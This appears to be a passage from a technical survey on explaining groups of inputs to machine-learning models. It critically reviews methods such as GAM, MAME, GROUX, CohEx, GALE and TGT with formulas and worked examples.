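Clustering can also separate members whose scores would cancel in an average. In simulated data from *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), a map of the raw inputs showed no meaningful clusters, but their SHAP scores formed four. One class contained two subgroups with opposite signs on two features. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) averages the SHAP scores within such clusters, and two of its averages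 also have opposite signs, one positive then negative and the other negative then positive. The rule that generated its data defined these subgroups, so the result shows that clustering can recover known groups, but not that every group it finds is real.

### GAM: medoids of ranked attributions

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which summarizes each group with a medoid instead of a mean. It has four steps:

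1. Take the absolute value of every score in an attribution and divide it by their total, so that the scores become shares that add up to 1.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of attributions by comparing how they rank the features.
3. Choose $K$ attributions at random as medoids and assign every attribution to the nearest one. Then replace each medoid with the member that has the lowest total distance to the rest of its group, and repeat.
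4. Report each medoid with the number of inputs in its group.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing $K$ using the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if attributions are much nearer to their own group than to any other.

One of their two distances is a weighted version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. For attributions with shares $p$ and $q$, it adds up a penalty for every pair of features that the two attributions rank in opposite orders:

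$$d(p,q) = \sum_{k<l} (p_k q_k)(p_l q_l)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{opposite orders for } k \text{ and } l]$$

The weights are meant to make a swap between important features count more than a swap between trivial ones, but they can produce strange results even with two features.

| Attributions | Distance |
|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) and (0.51, 0.49) | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.062 |
| (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90) | 0.008 |

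Two nearly identical attributions are almost eight times as far apart as two that credit opposite features. This happens because a feature gets a large weight only if it is important in both attributions. The other distance, based on squared differences in rank, uses the same products as weights and has the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues rejected k-means because it ignores rankings, but ordinary distance would have put these three pairs in a more sensible order.

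Unlike a mean, a medoid always describes at least one real case exactly, and an analyst can look that case up. If the medoid is chosen to minimize squared error, its error is at most twice the mean's, because a randomly drawn member has twice the mean's error on average. The medoid of the four flats was within this limit. GAM's medoids can exceed it because GAM chooses them by rank distance.

GAM's medoids also lack the signs and sizes of the original scores. If income and debt contribute +8 and −2 to one applicant's credit score and −4 and +1 to another's, GAM converts both attributions to (0.8, 0.2). It could then put the two applicants in one group and report that income mattered most, even though income raised one applicant's score and lowered the other's. GAM could also merge the mirror-image subgroups in the simulated SHAP data.

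### How well GAM worked

Ibrahim and colleagues generated data with two features, A and B. For some inputs, both features lay between 0 and 2 and only A determined the class. For the rest, both features lay between 3 and 5 and only B determined the class. They trained a small neural network, computed LIME attributions for 2,000 test inputs and applied GAM with two groups.

When A mattered for half the inputs, GAM found a group of 953 with 93% of the credit on A and a group of 1,047 with 95% on B. When A mattered for three-quarters of them, the groups had 1,436 and 564 members. These sizes are close to correct, but clustering the raw inputs would have worked too, since the two kinds of input do not overlap on either feature.

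The group sizes were much less reliable with other attribution methods. Integrated gradients gave sizes that varied greatly with the baseline. Even with a baseline chosen to give a neutral prediction, the group for A had only 610 members, although A determined the class for at least half the inputs in both experiments. This is a serious weakness, because the group sizes are much of what GAM adds to earlier methods.

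On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, GAM produced three groups with each of three attribution methods. On average, seven of the top ten features matched those of a separate decision-tree model. With DeepLIFT, a method that also compares each input with a baseline, the three groups shared an average of eight of their top ten features. Ibrahim and colleagues count this as agreement, but it also suggests that the groups were not very different.

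On the Iris flowers, three groups had a silhouette score of 0.95 and matched the three predicted species, apart from one flower. The groups therefore showed almost no divisions beyond those already in the predictions. Their medoids mostly agreed with the weights of a logistic regression. For one species, however, petal length had the largest weight but only 3% of the attribution in the medoid.

In a user test, 55 online workers saw a GAM chart for a credit model and had to remove the three least important of ten unnamed features. In 94% of cases, they chose the three that contained random noise. A single chart for the whole dataset might have worked as well, so the result is weak evidence that grouping helps. Another 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with SP-LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method of showing a few well-chosen cases. They split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME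 and no preference.

### MAME: a tree of explanations

GAM users have to choose the number of groups in advance. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020) introduces MAME, which avoids this by building a tree. The leaves are LIME explanations of single inputs, the root is one explanation for the whole dataset, and the levels in between explain groups that get larger toward the root.

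LIME fits a separate linear model for each input, but MAME fits them all together. With $\theta_i$ for the weights of input $i$'s linear model, MAME in its simplest form minimizes

$$\sum_i\Big[\sum_{z\in N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\big(f(z)-z^\top\theta_i\big)^2+\alpha_i\|\theta_i\|_1\Big]+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|_2$$

where $f$ is the original model, $N_i$ is LIME's set of altered copies of input $i$ and $\psi$ is their weighting by closeness. The squared term keeps each explanation close to the model's behaviour, and the $\alpha_i$ term keeps it short by pushing small weights to zero. The last term penalizes differences between the explanations of linked inputs, with $w_{ij}$ as the strength of each link.

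If $\beta$ is zero, the result is a separate LIME explanation for every input. MAME starts with a tiny $\beta$ and raises it by about 1% at a time. As $\beta$ grows, linked explanations move closer together, and MAME merges their inputs once the difference is negligible. Merged inputs stay together at all higher levels, so the merges form a tree.

MAME then fits one new linear model to the altered copies of all the members of each group. The result is closely related to an average. Without the $\alpha_i$ term, changing member $i$'s weights from $\theta_i$ to $\theta$ raises its squared error by $(\theta-\theta_i)^\top A_i(\theta-\theta_i)$, where $A_i=\sum_z\psi(x_i,z)\,zz^\top$. The shared weights with the lowest total error are therefore

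$$\theta=\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i A_i\theta_i$$

This is a weighted mean of the members' explanations, and it equals the plain mean if all the $A_i$ are the same. With one feature, slopes of 2 and 4, and $A_i$ of 1 and 3, the shared slope is 3.5, while the plain mean is 3.

The groups depend heavily on the links. In most of the experiments, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the inputs by the model's prediction and linked only those next to each other in the list. MAME merges only along links, so every group is then an unbroken stretch of the list. If large flats and new flats alternate in the list, MAME cannot group the large ones without including the new ones between them. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues advise users to build the links carefully, using domain knowledge or experiments.

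To explain a new input, MAME finds the nearest training input and returns its explanation at the chosen level. This is fast, but it would give the 64-year-old traveller the wrong explanation.

### How well MAME worked

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with SP-LIME and with Two Step, which runs LIME first, then clusters the explanations and reports the median of each cluster. They compared the methods on infidelity, as defined by Yeh and colleagues, using one change to each test input, from a baseline to the input's actual values.

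MAME had the lowest infidelity, or tied for it, in seven of ten comparisons. Its overall infidelity was 11% lower than SP-LIME's for random forests and 34% lower for neural networks. It was only 2% and 8% lower than Two Step's, so refitting explanations to the model gave a modest improvement over summarizing the existing ones. Because these figures are averages over all levels of the tree, they do not show how much fidelity the explanations lose between the leaves and the root, which users need to know when choosing a level.

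The user study tested a single level, with four groups. Thirty data scientists, ten for each method, studied explanations of a random forest that predicted loan repayment. They then assigned ten applications to the groups and guessed the probabilities the forest predicted.

| Method | Correct groups out of 10 | Mean squared error of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| MAME | 7.5 | 0.033 |
| SP-LIME | 2.9 | 0.110 |
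| Two Step | 0.7 | 0.109 |

The squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 18 percentage points with MAME and 33 with the others. This large difference suggests that MAME's groups were much easier to recognize. Random choices would have given 2.5 correct groups, so the Two Step participants did worse than chance. The study had no condition with a single global explanation, so it does not show how much people gained from having groups.

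An oil industry expert also examined MAME's groups for a model that predicts pump failures. At a level with four groups, two contained the same type of pump from different sets of manufacturers, although MAME had no links based on manufacturer. When the researchers added such links, MAME's four groups completely matched the expert's four sets of manufacturers, while Two Step's groups were mixed. This shows that MAME can use prior knowledge well, but it is not independent evidence for the groups.

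### GROUX: a model for each group

*Group Explainability Through Local Approximation* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) presents GROUX, which clusters inputs by their features, usually after re-encoding them, and trains a logistic regression on each group instead of summarizing attributions. A new input goes to the group with the nearest centre, and that group's regression makes the prediction. The regression's weights explain the prediction faithfully because they produced it. But GROUX explains only its own predictions, so a bank could not use it to understand a model it already has.

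The clustering also balances the outcomes within each group, because a regression cannot learn what separates accepted from rejected applicants if everyone in the group was rejected. On benchmark datasets, the regressions had a mean F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.84 within their own groups, compared with 0.70 for regressions trained on k-means clusters.

When GROUX also chose a group for each input, it scored 0.74 with the best settings for each dataset and 0.62 averaged over all settings. One logistic regression for the whole dataset scored 0.68. Some of the drop from 0.84 probably comes from assigning inputs to groups whose regressions do not suit them.

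In one run on the Adult income data, GROUX found three groups with average ages of 36, 39 and 45, for which the importance of education was 0.47, 0.16 and 0.02. Setzu and colleagues suggest that many people in the oldest group are already managers, so education matters less to their income. But average capital gains were also far higher in the youngest group, at 4,440 compared with 153 and 693, so age may not explain the difference in education's importance.

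Setzu and colleagues also describe an earlier method, ε-maps, that does average attributions. It keeps splitting the inputs until the variance of the explanations at the outer edges of each group is below a chosen limit, then reports each group's mean explanation. This controls the loss at the edges, but members in the middle could still have very different explanations.

### Groups that appear by chance

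Clustering algorithms divide data whether or not it contains separate groups. If one feature's scores follow a single bell curve, splitting them at the mean produces two groups and reduces within-group variance by 64%. A large drop in this variance is therefore weak evidence that the groups are distinct.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) tested this problem on clusters of trained models rather than inputs. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The models differed in their training patients and in how strongly fitting penalized large weights. Each model's explanation was its average attribution over 200 patients. For each set of training patients, Bensmail used k-means to divide the explanations into two to eight groups and kept the number of groups with the best silhouette score, or a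 single group if no division scored well enough.

The number of groups depended on the attribution method. With LIME, there were two groups for all 100 sets of training patients. With SHAP and the same models, there were three groups for 56 sets, two for 19 and four or more for 25.

In a smaller control experiment, Bensmail shuffled the labels to remove any real relationship between the genes and the diagnosis. The retrained models were less accurate than always guessing the more common label, but the procedure still returned two clusters on average. The number of clusters alone is therefore not evidence of anything.

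Bensmail instead recommends comparing the similarities between explanations. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for attributions that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. With real labels, every pair of explanations had a similarity above 0.5. In two versions of the control, only 51% and 67% of pairs were above 0.5.

Another test shows how a continuous range can look like separate groups. Bensmail trained 50 models on simulated data with two interchangeable copies of one useful signal, and the procedure returned five groups. The groups differed only in the share of credit given to the first copy, which was 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% or 5%.

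The shuffled-label control would also work for clusters of inputs. An analyst would shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, recompute the attributions for the same inputs and cluster them with the same settings. Clusters in the features can remain after shuffling, because a linear model's attributions are rescaled features. Groups that look equally distinct with real and shuffled outcomes may therefore come from the data or the clustering algorithm rather than from anything the model learned. Ibrahim and colleagues report no such control for GAM.

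Another useful check is to repeat the analysis with small random changes. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a separate linear model for each new input, giving the most weight to training cases with similar predicted outcomes. In a dataset of cars, for example, the number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. They then refit these models with added random noise and look for subgroups that persist. This can expose groups that arose by chance in the fit, but it cannot rule out an arbitrary division of a continuous range, because with enough data k-means would split the bell curve near its mean every time.

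## CohEx: recomputing attributions inside each group

GAM computes each input's attributions once and then groups the inputs. Meng and colleagues argue that the attributions should change with the groups. Their method, CohEx, recomputes each input's attributions using only data from its group, regroups the inputs by the new attributions, and repeats.

### How outsiders affect a group's average

Suppose two insurers set prices by age alone. Both charge 60 euros for travellers aged 65 or under, but the first charges 100 euros for older travellers, while the second still charges 60. SHAP scores depend on the background data. If half the customers in that data are over 65, the average price is 80 euros at the first insurer and 60 at the second. Age then scores −20 for every younger traveller at the first insurer and 0 at the second, and the group averages are the same. The two models therefore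 receive different explanations for a group they price identically.

Meng and colleagues consider this a defect because they want a group's explanation to depend only on how the model behaves within the group. LIME has the same problem because it fits its linear model to altered copies of the input, which can lie outside the group. According to *GLIME* (2023), these copies are often far from the input despite LIME's weighting, so the explanation often reflects the model's global behaviour.

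In the two-branch model that Amoukou and Brunel analysed, the first branch uses only features 1 and 2. Their formula implies that, for an input on this branch, SHAP leaks credit to feature 3 in proportion to the share of background data on the other branch. If the features are independent and the data split evenly, feature 1 gets 75% of the credit it would get in a plain sum, and feature 3 gets 25%. With background data from the first branch only, these figures become 100% and 0%. Recomputing the scores inside a group therefore removes the leak completely if the group lies within one branch.

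### The criteria

Write $\omega(X_j, x)$ for the attribution of input $x$ computed with group $X_j$ as the only data, and $e_j$ for the mean of these attributions over the group. Meng and colleagues measure what they call generalizability with the loss

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\|\omega(X_j,x)-e_j\|^2$$

where $X$ is the whole dataset and $k$ is the number of groups. This is the within-group variance, averaged over all inputs, but with recomputed scores. CohEx minimizes this loss plus a charge for having more groups than the user wants:

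$$\lambda\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{k-k^*}{|X|},\,0\right)}$$

Here $k^*$ is the desired number of groups and $\lambda$ scales the group-count term. The clustering penalty is the generalizability loss plus this term. All methods produced four groups in the main experiments, so the group-count term was zero and the penalty equaled the generalizability loss. The groups should also occupy separate regions of the input space, so that a user can tell where each explanation applies.

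To measure locality, Meng and colleagues build an altered model for each group. It matches the original model on the group's members, but for any other input it returns a random output with probability $p$. If $\tilde e_j$ is the group's explanation under the altered model, the locality loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|e_j-\tilde e_j\|^2\right]$$

The two insurers illustrate the kind of difference it measures. Their explanations of the younger group are 20 apart, a squared difference of 400.

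There are two measures of stability. Cohort stability is the agreement between the groups from repeated runs on the same data. With $a^i$ for the group assignments in run $i$ of $t$, it is

$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=2}^{t}\text{ARI}(a^1,a^i)$$

The ARI, or adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance would produce. (The published formula divides by $t$, which would make the reported scores of 100% impossible.) Importance stability concerns the explanations instead. It is the expected change when one random input $x$ joins a group:

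$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|e_j-e_{X_j\cup\{x\}}\|^2\right]$$

Despite its name, a lower value of this measure is better.

### The loop

CohEx works as follows:

1. It picks $k$ inputs at random as centroids and assigns every input to the nearest one.
2. It recomputes each member's attribution using only its group's data. With SHAP, for example, the group becomes the background.
3. It averages the new attributions in each group.
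4. It passes the inputs and their new attributions to a clustering algorithm, which forms new groups.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the loss has stopped falling for a set number of rounds.
6. It restarts from new random centroids several times and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

The clustering algorithm in step 4 tries adding and removing centroids. It always assigns inputs to the nearest centroid by their features, but judges each grouping by how similar the attributions are. For the three insurance customers aged 20, 60 and 66, centroids at 60 and 66 would separate the 66-year-old, who pays a surcharge, from the other two, who do not. But the boundary between the groups would be at 63, so a 64-year-old would still get the wrong explanation.

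K-means must eventually stop because each step lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged. CohEx has no such guarantee, because regrouping changes the attributions and therefore the loss itself. Suppose a model multiplies two features and a group contains the inputs (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The output is 2 for each. With the whole group as background, all the SHAP scores are zero, and so is the loss. If we then split the positive inputs from the negative ones, the recomputed scores are (−0.75, 0.75) for (1, 2) and (0.75, −0.75) for (2, 1), and the negative pair has scores of the same sizes. The loss rises to 1.125, although splitting a group can never raise the loss when attributions are fixed. A regrouping that doesn't raise the loss under the old scores can therefore raise it under the new ones, and the loop could alternate between groupings. The stopping rule in step 5 ensures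 that CohEx ends, but the final grouping may not be the best one.

Some attributions, such as the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, use no data apart from the input. Recomputing them inside a group returns the same scores, so CohEx only needs to compute the attributions once and then cluster once. Meng and colleagues warn that the result may not satisfy their locality criterion. This matters little in practice for a plain gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour immediately around the input.

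For other methods, the loop requires a lot of computation. Ten restarts of 20 rounds each would compute every attribution 200 times, and Meng and colleagues suggest using fewer samples per attribution to save time. For SHAP, a table of precomputed scores could avoid most of this work. A SHAP score against a set of background inputs is the average of the scores against each of them separately, so one can compute the scores for every pair of inputs once and then only take new averages after each regrouping. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar table for simpler effects. The table's size grows with the square of the number of inputs, and 1,000 inputs with ten features would need ten million scores, so the paper uses samples of 600 inputs.

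### Patients, bicycles and digits

Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with three alternatives: the one-pass version, which they call hierarchical, and adapted forms of VINE and REPID, which earlier work used to group effect curves. The adapted VINE clusters attributions, and the adapted REPID uses a decision tree to split the inputs so that the attributions within each part are similar.

The first experiment used artificial patient data with two features, age and the share of family members with a disease. The model was a decision tree with two levels of splits, and the attributions came from LIME. LIME scored age above family history for almost every patient, so no grouping of those fixed scores could yield a group in which family history ranked first. CohEx produced such a group, and Meng and colleagues argue that it should exist because the tree's decision in that region depends mainly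 on family history. This is their best evidence that recomputing attributions can reveal something true about the model, although it comes from one region of a very simple tree.

For the second experiment, they trained an XGBoost model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained it with SHAP.

| Measure | CohEx | One pass | VINE | REPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering penalty | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
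| Locality loss | 0.50 | 3.19 | 3.60 | 2.53 |
| Change when one input joins | 0.10 | 2.60 | 3.08 | 2.11 |
| Agreement between runs (ARI) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

CohEx did best on the first three measures, but its groups varied greatly from run to run, while REPID produced the same groups every time. Two analysts who ran CohEx on the same model and data could therefore give the same customer different group explanations. Meng and colleagues attribute the variation to the trial and error in the clustering and recomputation, and leave the problem to future work.

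The low locality loss mainly shows that CohEx works as designed. The loss is not zero, partly because SHAP mixes the features of different group members. In the earlier drug example, the two patients take doses of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Even with only these two patients as background, SHAP also runs the model on (2, 2) and (0, 0), doses that neither patient takes.

The changes of 2 to 3 in the third row of the table are surprisingly large, because one extra input can barely move the mean of a large group when scores are fixed. Meng and colleagues let the alternatives recompute their scores after the input joined the group. The changes may therefore be differences between the original scores and recomputed ones. If so, most of the change came from the new background, not the extra input.

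The third experiment used 200 images of handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST, a standard dataset. The model was a small neural network trained on all ten digits, and the attributions came from DeepLIFT. Every method produced groups of very uneven size, and three of VINE's four groups contained only a few images. The table gives the clustering penalties for this experiment and for the others that Meng and colleagues ran with different attributions.

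| Experiment | CohEx | One pass | VINE | REPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, LIME | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Patients, SHAP | 0.0091 | 0.0350 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Bicycles, LIME | 0.059 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Digits, DeepLIFT | 1.31 | 1.94 | 1.55 | 1.35 |

CohEx's advantage over REPID on the digits is 0.04, far smaller than the standard deviation of CohEx's results, which is 0.30. On the bicycle data with LIME, its advantage over VINE is also well within the standard deviation. In that experiment, no method's groups, including REPID's, agreed from run to run more than expected by chance, probably because LIME's scores are unstable.

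With SHAP on the patient data, VINE and REPID both beat CohEx, with penalties of almost exactly zero. A small decision tree has few distinct outputs, so its SHAP scores take only a few distinct values, and four groups are enough to separate them. Groups that reproduce every member's SHAP scores describe the tree accurately in those terms. Meng and colleagues consider these explanations less informative because some groups have the same scores, whereas CohEx gives "a more nuanced importance". That nuance would be an advantage only if it helped to predict the tree's behaviour, which the experiment did not test.

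Meng and colleagues also plotted the generalizability loss against the number of groups for the patient data, averaged over ten trials. The loss falls as groups are added, fastest for CohEx, and the ranking of the four methods stays the same. CohEx's results vary more between trials when there are many groups. The plot can help a user find the point where adding more groups reduces the loss only slightly.

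At the far end of such a plot, every input is its own group. Recomputed SHAP scores are then all zero, because each input is its own background and is compared only with itself. These scores therefore cannot be equivalent to a local explanation, as Meng and colleagues describe this case. Part of any fall in the loss may come from scores shrinking as the groups get smaller.

### What a lower penalty shows

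The clustering penalty compares each method's group means with that method's own attributions. VINE, REPID and the one-pass version summarize the original attributions, while CohEx can change the attributions it summarizes. Meng and colleagues say that CohEx achieves a lower variance than VINE because it "edits the importance". The penalty therefore does not show whether CohEx's explanations are closer to the members' original attributions.

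In the rent example, two of the four flats are large and have the original attribution (4, 0) for area and age. The other two are in new buildings and have (0, 4). If each pair forms a group, the plain means match every flat's original attribution exactly, so their error is 0. Recomputing the attributions inside each group gives (0, 0) for all four flats, because the flats in each pair are identical. Both methods have a penalty of zero, but the recomputed attributions have an error of 16 against the original ones, the same as a blank explanation.

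The recomputed scores are correct, but they use a different baseline. As Laberge and colleagues explain, effects computed with background data from one region describe the model relative to its average prediction in that region. The original score of +4 shows why a large flat costs more than the average flat, while the recomputed score of 0 shows that its size does not make it more expensive than the other flat in its group. A tenant who wants to know why large flats are expensive needs the original score, and someone comparing two large flats needs the recomputed one. In the insurer example, a 30-year-old does pay 20 euros less than the first insurer's average customer, although Meng and colleagues treat the gap between −20 and 0 as a leak from outside the group.

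Features that define a group tend to lose their importance inside it. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model of bicycle rentals. By a standard measure, whether a day was a working day was the second most important feature overall, but it had no importance within regions that contained only working days or only other days. The paper points out that the feature still matters, because it determines which region an input belongs to. The same effect may explain why CohEx's explanations of the bicycle model gave more weight to minor features, while one feature dominated most groups under the other methods. Readers therefore need the description of a group as well as its recomputed explanation.

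The digit experiment has a similar ambiguity. DeepLIFT produces separate scores for each of the ten digits, and CohEx reduced the scores for digits other than 7 and 9. Meng and colleagues count this as a more specific explanation of the task. The result is useful to someone who wants to know how the network tells a 7 from a 9, but the network can also mistake a 7 for a 1, and the reduced scores would make that error harder to investigate.

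The published formula also causes a problem with signed SHAP scores. When a group serves as its own background, each feature's scores average exactly zero over the group, just as they do over a whole dataset. If CohEx followed the formula literally, every group's explanation would be all zeros and the locality loss would be zero. The reported losses are above zero, so the experiments must have departed from the formula, perhaps by using absolute scores or only a sample of each group as background.

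A fairer comparison would score every method's groups and explanations against both the original and the recomputed attributions. It would also test fidelity to the model, for example by deletion, since neither set of attributions is guaranteed to be right. Meng and colleagues report neither this scoring nor a fidelity test.

### GALE: another way to change the scores

Meng and colleagues also combined VINE and REPID with GALE, a set of methods for turning LIME scores into a ranking for a whole dataset. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas introduced GALE in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019) to correct a bias in the ranking that Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed for text. That ranking takes the square root of a word's summed absolute scores, so common words such as "the" rank high even if each occurrence matters little.

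GALE's remedy is to give less weight to words whose scores are spread over many classes. Let $p_{cj}$ be the share of word $j$'s importance that comes from documents the model assigns to class $c$. The spread is the entropy of these shares, and the weight is a rescaled version of it:

$$H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj},\qquad w_j=1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. With two classes, a word whose importance is evenly divided has an entropy of 0.69, and one that matters in a single class has an entropy of 0. If these are the extremes, their weights are 0 and 1, and a word with a 90–10 division has a weight of 0.53.

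Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked words from each document and recording how much the probability of the predicted class fell. With the original ranking, it fell only slightly more than when words were removed at random. With GALE's reweighted ranking, it fell clearly more, both on short reviews and on newsgroup posts with 20 topics. On the reviews, which had only two classes, a simple average of absolute scores did slightly better than GALE's ranking.

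This weighting suits a whole dataset but conflicts with locality. A feature's weight depends on its scores across all classes and inputs, so a change in the model outside a group can change the explanation inside it. On the patient data, adding GALE raised VINE's locality loss from 0.027 to 0.101 and REPID's from 0.030 to 0.098. On the digits, the losses at least roughly doubled. Meng and colleagues could not use GALE on the bicycle data because GALE requires classes.

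The rescaling causes another problem when there are few features. The feature with the highest entropy always gets a weight of zero, so with only two features, GALE deletes either age or family history from every patient's explanation. Yet with LIME, GALE lowered REPID's clustering penalty from 0.0012 to 0.0005, slightly below CohEx's 0.0006. Deleting a feature removes all the variation in its scores, so the group means fit better even though the explanations are worse. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence for any method that changes the scores before measuring the fit.

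### Later work

No other team appears to have published a rerun of the CohEx experiments. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues call the method heuristic and describe it as a way to find regions in which features interact less. That description does not quite fit, because CohEx would split the flats in the rent model by size and age even though that model has no interactions to reduce. CohEx represents each group by one score per feature, and flats of different sizes have different scores for area.

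*GRANITE* splits the inputs with a decision tree chosen so that two kinds of explanation agree within each region. Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on separate test data. For one model of bicycle rentals, three levels of splits reduced the disagreement between individual effect curves and their mean to 4% of its original size. A similar test of CohEx on new inputs would show whether its groups are useful beyond the data used to form them.

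Amoukou and Brunel provide some indirect evidence about fidelity to the model, though they did not test CohEx. They set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how much an XGBoost model's performance fell. On a diabetes dataset, averaging SHAP scores within clusters did no better than using each input's own SHAP scores. The method of Laberge and colleagues, which computes explanations inside regions, did best among the existing methods, and Amoukou and Brunel's own regional method did better still. This fits the idea that explanations computed inside a region can describe a model better than averages of ordinary SHAP scores. But the methods also choose their regions differently, so the improvement may come partly or entirely from better regions rather than from recomputing the scores.

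## Explaining what separates two groups of points

The methods so far summarize what a group's members have in common, but a user may instead want to know what separates one group from another. For example, a biologist might measure thousands of genes in each of many cells, then use a model to reduce each cell's measurements to two coordinates and plot the cell as a point. The points form clusters, but the axes have no obvious meaning. The biologist wants to know which gene measurements would have to change to move the cells in one cluster to another.

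In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) explain the difference between two groups with a translation, a list of amounts to add to the features of every member of one group so that the model places them in the other. Unlike an average attribution, a translation implies a prediction about each member, which anyone can test by adding those amounts to the member's features and running the model again.

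### Means, gradients and translations

The simplest candidate explanation is the difference of means, which is one group's mean input minus the other's. Computing it doesn't require access to the model, so it also includes differences that have no effect on the plot. Suppose a plot's only coordinate equals feature 1, and two groups' means differ by 4 on feature 1 and by 10 on feature 2. The difference of means is (4, 10). Keeping only the larger number to shorten the explanation gives (0, 10), and adding that to the inputs doesn't move any points on the plot.

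Integrated gradients can take the model into account. The baseline is a point from the first group, the input is a point from the second, and the output is one coordinate of the plot. Averaging the scores over all such pairs explains the two groups, which is a form of explain-then-average. In the example, this method gives feature 2 a score of zero. But the scores are in units of the plot, so they show how much each feature contributes to the gap between the groups, not how far the feature would have to change.

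Plumb and colleagues' own method, Transitive Global Translations (TGT), learns the amounts directly. Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, who repeated the work independently, give the loss that TGT minimizes for groups $A$ and $B$:

$$\|r(\bar x_A+\delta)-\bar r_B\|_2^2+\lambda\|\delta\|_1$$

Here $r$ is the model that computes the plot, $\bar x_A$ is the mean input of group $A$, $\bar r_B$ is the mean position of group $B$ on the plot and $\delta$ is the translation. The first term moves the mean of $A$ to the middle of $B$. The second term pushes small changes to zero, which keeps the explanation short. With $\lambda = 1$, the example's solution is (3.5, 0), which correctly leaves out feature 2, although the second term also shrinks the change in feature 1 from 4 to 3.5.

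The loss treats group $A$ as a single average input, so TGT is a form of average-then-explain. If the model is nonlinear, a translation that works for the mean may not work for individual members of the group.

TGT also explains the plot rather than the data. The groups in the example differ by 10 on feature 2, and a biologist studying the cells may care more about that difference than about the plot. The plotting method can even create the clusters. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), UMAP, a popular plotting method, produced qualitatively the same picture from a real single-cell dataset and from an artificial one whose points were all nearly the same distance apart.

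### Consistency among three groups

With three or more groups, the explanations should be consistent with each other. Symmetry requires the explanation from $B$ to $A$ to be the reverse of the one from $A$ to $B$. Transitivity requires the explanations from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ to add up to the one from $A$ to $C$. If going from $A$ to $B$ means adding 20 to blood pressure, and going from $B$ to $C$ means adding 10 to age, then going from $A$ to $C$ should mean adding both.

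The difference of means always has these properties. TGT has them by design, because it learns one translation $\delta_i$ from a reference group to each other group and defines the translation from group $i$ to group $j$ as $\delta_j-\delta_i$. For six groups, a reader needs only five translations to work out all 15 pairwise differences.

Averaged integrated gradients can violate transitivity. Suppose the plotted coordinate is the product of two features, which are (0, 0) for every member of $A$, (2, 0) for every member of $B$ and (2, 2) for every member of $C$.

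| Step | Score for feature 1 | Score for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ to $B$ | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ to $C$ | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0 | 4 |
| $A$ to $C$ directly | 2 | 2 |

The totals agree, as completeness requires, but the credit differs because the direct path from $A$ to $C$ doesn't pass through $B$. Averaging over pairs changes nothing here, since all the pairs are the same. Symmetry does hold, because the path from $B$ to $A$ is the path from $A$ to $B$ in reverse. Symmetry can fail if the output is the distance to the target group instead of a fixed coordinate, because reversing the direction then changes the function being explained.

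Shortening TGT's explanations can also break transitivity. If $\delta_B$ is (3, 0) and $\delta_C$ is (0, 2), each uses one feature, but the translation from $B$ to $C$ is (−3, 2), which uses two. Cutting it to (−3, 0) would make the translations from the reference group to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ add up to (0, 0) instead of $\delta_C$.

### Does one translation work for every member?

Plumb and colleagues use two measures to test a translation on individual members. Correctness is the share of the first group's members that land near some member of the second group on the plot. Coverage is the share of the second group's members that have some translated point nearby:

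$$\text{correctness}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf 1\big[\exists\, b\in B:\|r(a+\delta)-r(b)\|_2^2\le\epsilon\big]$$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf 1\big[\exists\, a\in A:\|r(a+\delta)-r(b)\|_2^2\le\epsilon\big]$$

(Both formulas printed by Reijnaers and colleagues sum over the wrong group.) Both metrics measure a kind of fidelity to the model, since computing them requires running it on the changed inputs. They depend on $\epsilon$, which sets how close points must be to count as near. A large enough $\epsilon$ would make any translation look perfect.

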